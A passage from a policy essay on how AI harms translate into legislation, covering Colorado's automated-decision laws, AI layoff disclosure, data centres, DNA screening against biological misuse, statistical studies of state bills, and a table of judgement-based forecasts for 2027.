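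One reason for the misses is that adding up points treats the features as interchangeable, when a president's opposition to a bill can outweigh several features in its favour. The list also omits organised supporters, such as Tennessee's music industry. Existing legal power is hard to score because it makes agency action more likely but gives legislators a reason not to pass a new law.

Adding an item for organised supporters would improve the fit without proving anything, because seven weights and a pass mark are eight adjustable numbers and the table has only nine rows. Someone could choose weights that reproduced nearly every result without learning anything about the next case. Some scores are also debatable, and the person scoring already knew which bills had passed. Chatbots, for example, would gain a point if "the main remedy" meant California's SB 243 after its amendments. A fair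 test would have two people score new harms separately before any legislature voted on them.

Colorado's 2026 session partly tests the checklist, because one legislature considered many AI harms under the same governor. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, records that legislators passed protections for children using chatbots and limits on AI in psychotherapy. They shelved three bills restricting what data the police and other agencies could obtain, and two on data centres. Governor Polis vetoed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. This fits the checklist's emphasis on victims and opposition, since the successful bills protected children and patients, while the failed ones would have limited police powers or affected a wide range of businesses. One session in one state can't establish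 which mattered more.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of a group by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against it, without a disaster or scandal to prompt it. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* reports that the bill came from a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers, organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Technology groups urged Governor Jared Polis to reject the bill, but he signed it that May "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

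The law required AI developers, and the organisations using their systems, to take steps to prevent discrimination. Those organisations also had to run a risk-management programme and tell the attorney general about discrimination they found or could reasonably foresee. These duties were due to start in February 2026, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Polis almost immediately promised to change the law, as did the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez.

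They failed in the spring of 2025 and again that August, in a special session that Polis called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that consumer groups, unions and some technology companies reached the outline of a deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed the next day, mainly over how liable companies should be when their systems discriminate. Legislators instead postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

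In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the federal government asked to join the case. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to state AI rules. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

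The lawsuit probably did little to shape the replacement. A working group that Polis had formed in October 2025 published its proposal in mid-March, before xAI sued, and legislators adopted it nearly word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 less than two weeks after its introduction, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

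The new law mostly replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with duties to inform people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists what organisations must do from 1 January 2027 if software materially influences an important decision about someone:

- tell people that they are using the software
- explain its role in plain language within 30 days if the decision goes against the person
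- let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if it can be fixed. People can still sue over discrimination under older laws, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between the developer and the user of the software.

Industry is still asking for more time. Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, proposed that obligations start at least 12 months after the state publishes its final rules. The attorney general's office had kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won the November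 election for attorney general, so she will soon decide whether to keep that approach.

Colorado's experience fits Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics without a scandal. Legislators could pass a law that placed costs on organised companies, but they could not defend it for two years without public anger to keep the companies under pressure. Discrimination by software rarely creates such anger, because people who don't get an interview seldom learn that software was involved, and bias may be visible only across thousands of decisions. The new notices could change this, because some rejected applicants will learn from them what happened and could become the identifiable victims in a later campaign.

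### Layoffs and data centres

Job loss gets the checklist's point for clear blame because employers themselves attribute job cuts to AI. They cited it for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025. The figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). But a company may find it more flattering to blame automation than falling sales, so the stated reasons may not be what caused the cuts.

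Legislators have begun to address AI-related layoffs by requiring disclosure. Federal law and similar state laws already require large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since 1 October, employers in Connecticut have had to say in those notices whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed a law requiring employers in California to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. The law does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size of layoff covered, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

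Another part of California's package goes further on individual dismissals, barring employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire someone, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a release from the governor's office. The head of the state's union federation praised four of the bills and said workers had demanded them. This is closer to Wilson's interest-group politics than to a response to a shock, since unions can press for a law every year without waiting for an accident.

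None of these laws stops an employer from replacing workers with software. A ban or a tax would meet much stronger resistance, and legislators would have to decide which jobs AI had replaced. Disclosure may still make later laws easier to pass because it produces regular official figures, and Kingdon counted such figures as another way for officials to recognise a problem. But it also gives employers a reason to stop mentioning AI.

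Data centres affect a definable place, which should help their opponents, because residents can blame a particular building for noise or higher electricity bills. But the same building may bring tax revenue and construction work to the area, so local interests can conflict. One of Colorado's two failed bills would have set requirements for the centres' development, electricity supply and environmental impact, while the other would have exempted qualifying centres from sales tax for 20 years.

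A state doesn't always need a new statute to act, because utility regulators and local planning boards already have some control over these projects. Texas did pass one in 2025, after demand for electricity grew rapidly. It sets conditions for connecting very large users to the grid and allows the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency. Legislators could present the law as protecting the power supply, so they did not have to take a position on AI.

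### Biological misuse

Legislation against biological misuse has an unusual advantage because the companies it could regulate have asked for it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons. Semafor reported their warning that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. Their support removes one likely source of opposition, but if Congress required suppliers to screen orders of custom-made DNA, much of the cost would fall on those suppliers rather than on AI companies.

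Screening is the most developed remedy, but the Trump administration's replacement for the Biden-era policy is still overdue. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a White House official called the old policy inadequate and said work on a stronger one was continuing. The White House had about 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term. Under Trump it has relied at times on a few temporary staff, including a junior fellow without a security clearance.

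There were signs of renewed interest that summer. OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and the White House was reportedly starting a new initiative. Researchers also reported in *Science* that they had used AI to engineer new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Microsoft researchers had earlier used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that screening software missed, and then helped to fix the gaps. A statute that named one screening method could therefore become outdated quickly. Congress would do better to require screening and let an agency update the technical standard.

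A revised policy would probably have the same gap as Biden's order, which could not apply to buyers without federal grants. Only a statute could cover every sale in the country, and no attack has made one urgent. Some biologists also oppose tight rules because the same methods are used in medicine. They complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August.

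### What the statistics show

Statistical studies cover many more bills than the case histories do, but none tests directly whether a shock leads to a law. The most useful come from Denford, Dawson and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Their 2026 paper, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found that younger, richer and more Democratic states introduced the most AI bills. Of the remaining states, some appeared to lack money and expertise, while others were ideologically reluctant to regulate.

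*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tracks 386 bills from the 2025 sessions, as of 20 October that year, and sorts them into three themes. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", 44 passed (38.6%), compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust and a still lower share of bills to protect individuals. The researchers suspect that governance bills pass more often because they mostly build institutions and provoke little ideological resistance.

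An earlier article in the series found that bills against non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material were the most numerous, but that none had become law when the team checked. This is weaker evidence than it seems that sympathetic victims are not enough to get a bill passed, because many states already had such laws and many of the 2025 bills were still pending. It does show that the number of bills on a subject is a poor guide to what will pass.

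The team used qualitative comparative analysis to identify combinations of conditions that tended to accompany passage. This method does not estimate how much each condition raises the odds. Bills tended not to pass in states with few technology businesses or highly educated workers. They also stalled in rich Democratic-leaning states, where the team speculates that technology companies resisted them. Six conditions allow 64 combinations, more than there are states, so some patterns may be accidental. The analysis also compares states rather than harms, and it counts a bill creating a study group the same as one creating new liability.

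A separate online analysis tested whether news coverage leads to regulation, using a worldwide database of news articles from 2015 to 2025, Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events. It covered both AI and nuclear energy. After ChatGPT's release, regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month, while coverage was unusually positive. The amount of coverage did not improve predictions of regulatory events that already accounted for search interest. Alarming headlines may therefore matter less than public attention to the technology.

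That conclusion is tentative. Public attention, news coverage, AI use and regulation all rose over the same years, and the tests could not establish that attention led to regulation. One person chose what counted as a regulatory event, and different choices could also change the results. The analysis's estimate of China's median delay between a new AI capability and a binding rule is either 10 or 31 months, depending on how it groups the cases.

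Databases of AI incidents may help researchers look for a link between harm and law, but the number of incidents they record does not measure risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rise may mean AI has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are reporting more of its failures. The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over more than ten years, reported after an average delay of 170 days. California's compulsory collision reports and mileage records gave a much firmer basis for judging whether the cars were getting safer.

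Claims about AI harm can also get more publicity than the evidence supports. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the database's own blog that said deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study". What Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade could begin this way.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the same database and found that outsiders, such as journalists, users and regulators, had detected 95% of them. The true share is probably lower, because companies may fix many of the problems they detect before anyone else hears of them. The study mainly searched incident reports for evidence that companies had followed existing European and American standards, and did not examine whether the incidents led to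 new laws.

Reported incidents and state AI laws have both increased since 2016, but the growing use of AI could explain both increases. A better study would start with a fixed sample of incidents and record which ones legislators did and did not cite in bills, hearings and floor speeches over the next two years.

### Which shocks might be big enough?

*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a panel that the International Association of Privacy Professionals held in Dublin in June 2026 on the shock that governments "won't be able to ignore". The panel considered cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures in critical infrastructure such as banking. Gill Whitehead of the University of Oxford thought people had a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected more incidents to bring more regulation. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute warned that it is hard to prove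 that a chatbot caused harm when a child talks with it privately. He said that getting enough evidence about social media had taken whistleblowers and companies' internal studies.

The checklist omits how quickly governments might have to act, which matters in Whitehead's banking scenario. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within about 48 hours in 2023 because depositors lost confidence, though AI was not the cause. A similar panic after an AI failure would force governments to act before anyone had established blame. They would probably use emergency financial powers first and legislate later, if at all. The panellists were giving informed opinions on three subjects the organisers had chosen in advance, so the discussion is not evidence that other shocks matter less.

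People who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have published a stricter test of whether a warning shot would succeed. Under their test, the event must be likely to happen early enough for governments to respond, and it must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result, and a suitable policy must be ready.

The most useful addition is the condition that the event must turn people against AI, because anger at an event can lead to more use of AI as easily as to less. After a cyberattack, companies may buy AI to defend themselves, much as Hugging Face wanted more capable tools after the breach. After a pandemic, governments may want AI to speed up vaccine research. Investigators might also never prove that AI helped create the virus, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19.

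The test sets a very high bar, because an event passes only if it would stop the development of superintelligence. An event could fail and still lead to a useful law on DNA screening or incident reporting. The test's supporters also graded the scenarios themselves, and already believed that governments should not wait. Still, their conclusion that there may be no successful warning shot is consistent with how Washington responded to Mythos and the breach.

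The best precedent for an attack on infrastructure is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, which led to fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. The Transportation Security Administration, which already had authority over pipelines, issued its first binding order within the month. Congress passed a broader law on reporting cyberattacks ten months later, and the agency responsible then needed years to write the detailed rules. If an AI-assisted attack cut off power, fuel or payments for at least 100,000 Americans for a day, there would be perhaps a 75% chance of a federal agency issuing binding requirements within 90 days. Congress would be much less likely to pass a new statute in that time.

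### Predictions for 2027

State legislatures are the most likely to pass new statutes, especially where people have already suffered harm and another state has a law to copy. Dangers that officials see as national security threats are more likely to lead to executive action, because the president can use existing powers and Congress is slow. Voluntary pledges are most likely where the government wants companies to take precautions but does not want to compel them.

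The percentages below are judgements and do not come from a statistical model. Each prediction covers the 2027 calendar year unless another date appears.

| Likely route | Prediction | Chance | Reason | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | At least five states enact new laws on chatbots and children | 90% | Parents are campaigning, and several states have laws to copy | Four or fewer do |
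| State statute | At least three more states require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs | 65% | Unions want it, and states can amend existing notice laws | Two or fewer do |
| State statute | At least three states enact laws on who pays for large data centres' grid costs | 80% | Electricity bills matter to voters in both parties | Two or fewer do |
| State statute, weakly enforced | No company pays a penalty under Colorado's new law on automated decisions | 90% | Companies get 60 days to fix most violations | The attorney general announces a payment |
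| No federal statute | Congress enacts no law requiring safety tests or audits of frontier models | 85% | Supporters need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers | Such a law is on the books |
| No federal statute | Congress enacts no law requiring all American DNA suppliers to screen orders | 70% | The idea has support but no recent event behind it | Such a law is on the books |
| Executive action | The White House publishes its revised DNA-screening policy by 30 September | 70% | Work is under way, and it needs no vote in Congress | No policy appears by that date |
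| Executive action | A federal agency formally restricts access to a named American frontier model | 55% | The Commerce Department did so in 2026, and models are becoming more capable | No agency announces a restriction |
| Voluntary pledge | At least one of the six companies in the White House accord publishes no findings from an outside safety audit | 90% | The accord sets no deadline for finishing audits and no penalty | All six publish findings |

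Readers can score the list at the end of 2027 with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the squared difference between each prediction's chance, written as a decimal, and its outcome (1 if it came true, 0 if it did not), averaged over the nine predictions. Lower is better. Giving every prediction a 50% chance would score 0.25. If the percentages in the table are well judged, the expected score is about 0.16.

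If Congress passed a strict frontier AI law in a year without a major incident, it would suggest that shocks and presidential opposition matter less than the American cases imply. If few states acted on chatbots, even though parents are campaigning and there are laws to copy, that would count against the checklist's emphasis on victims and ready remedies.
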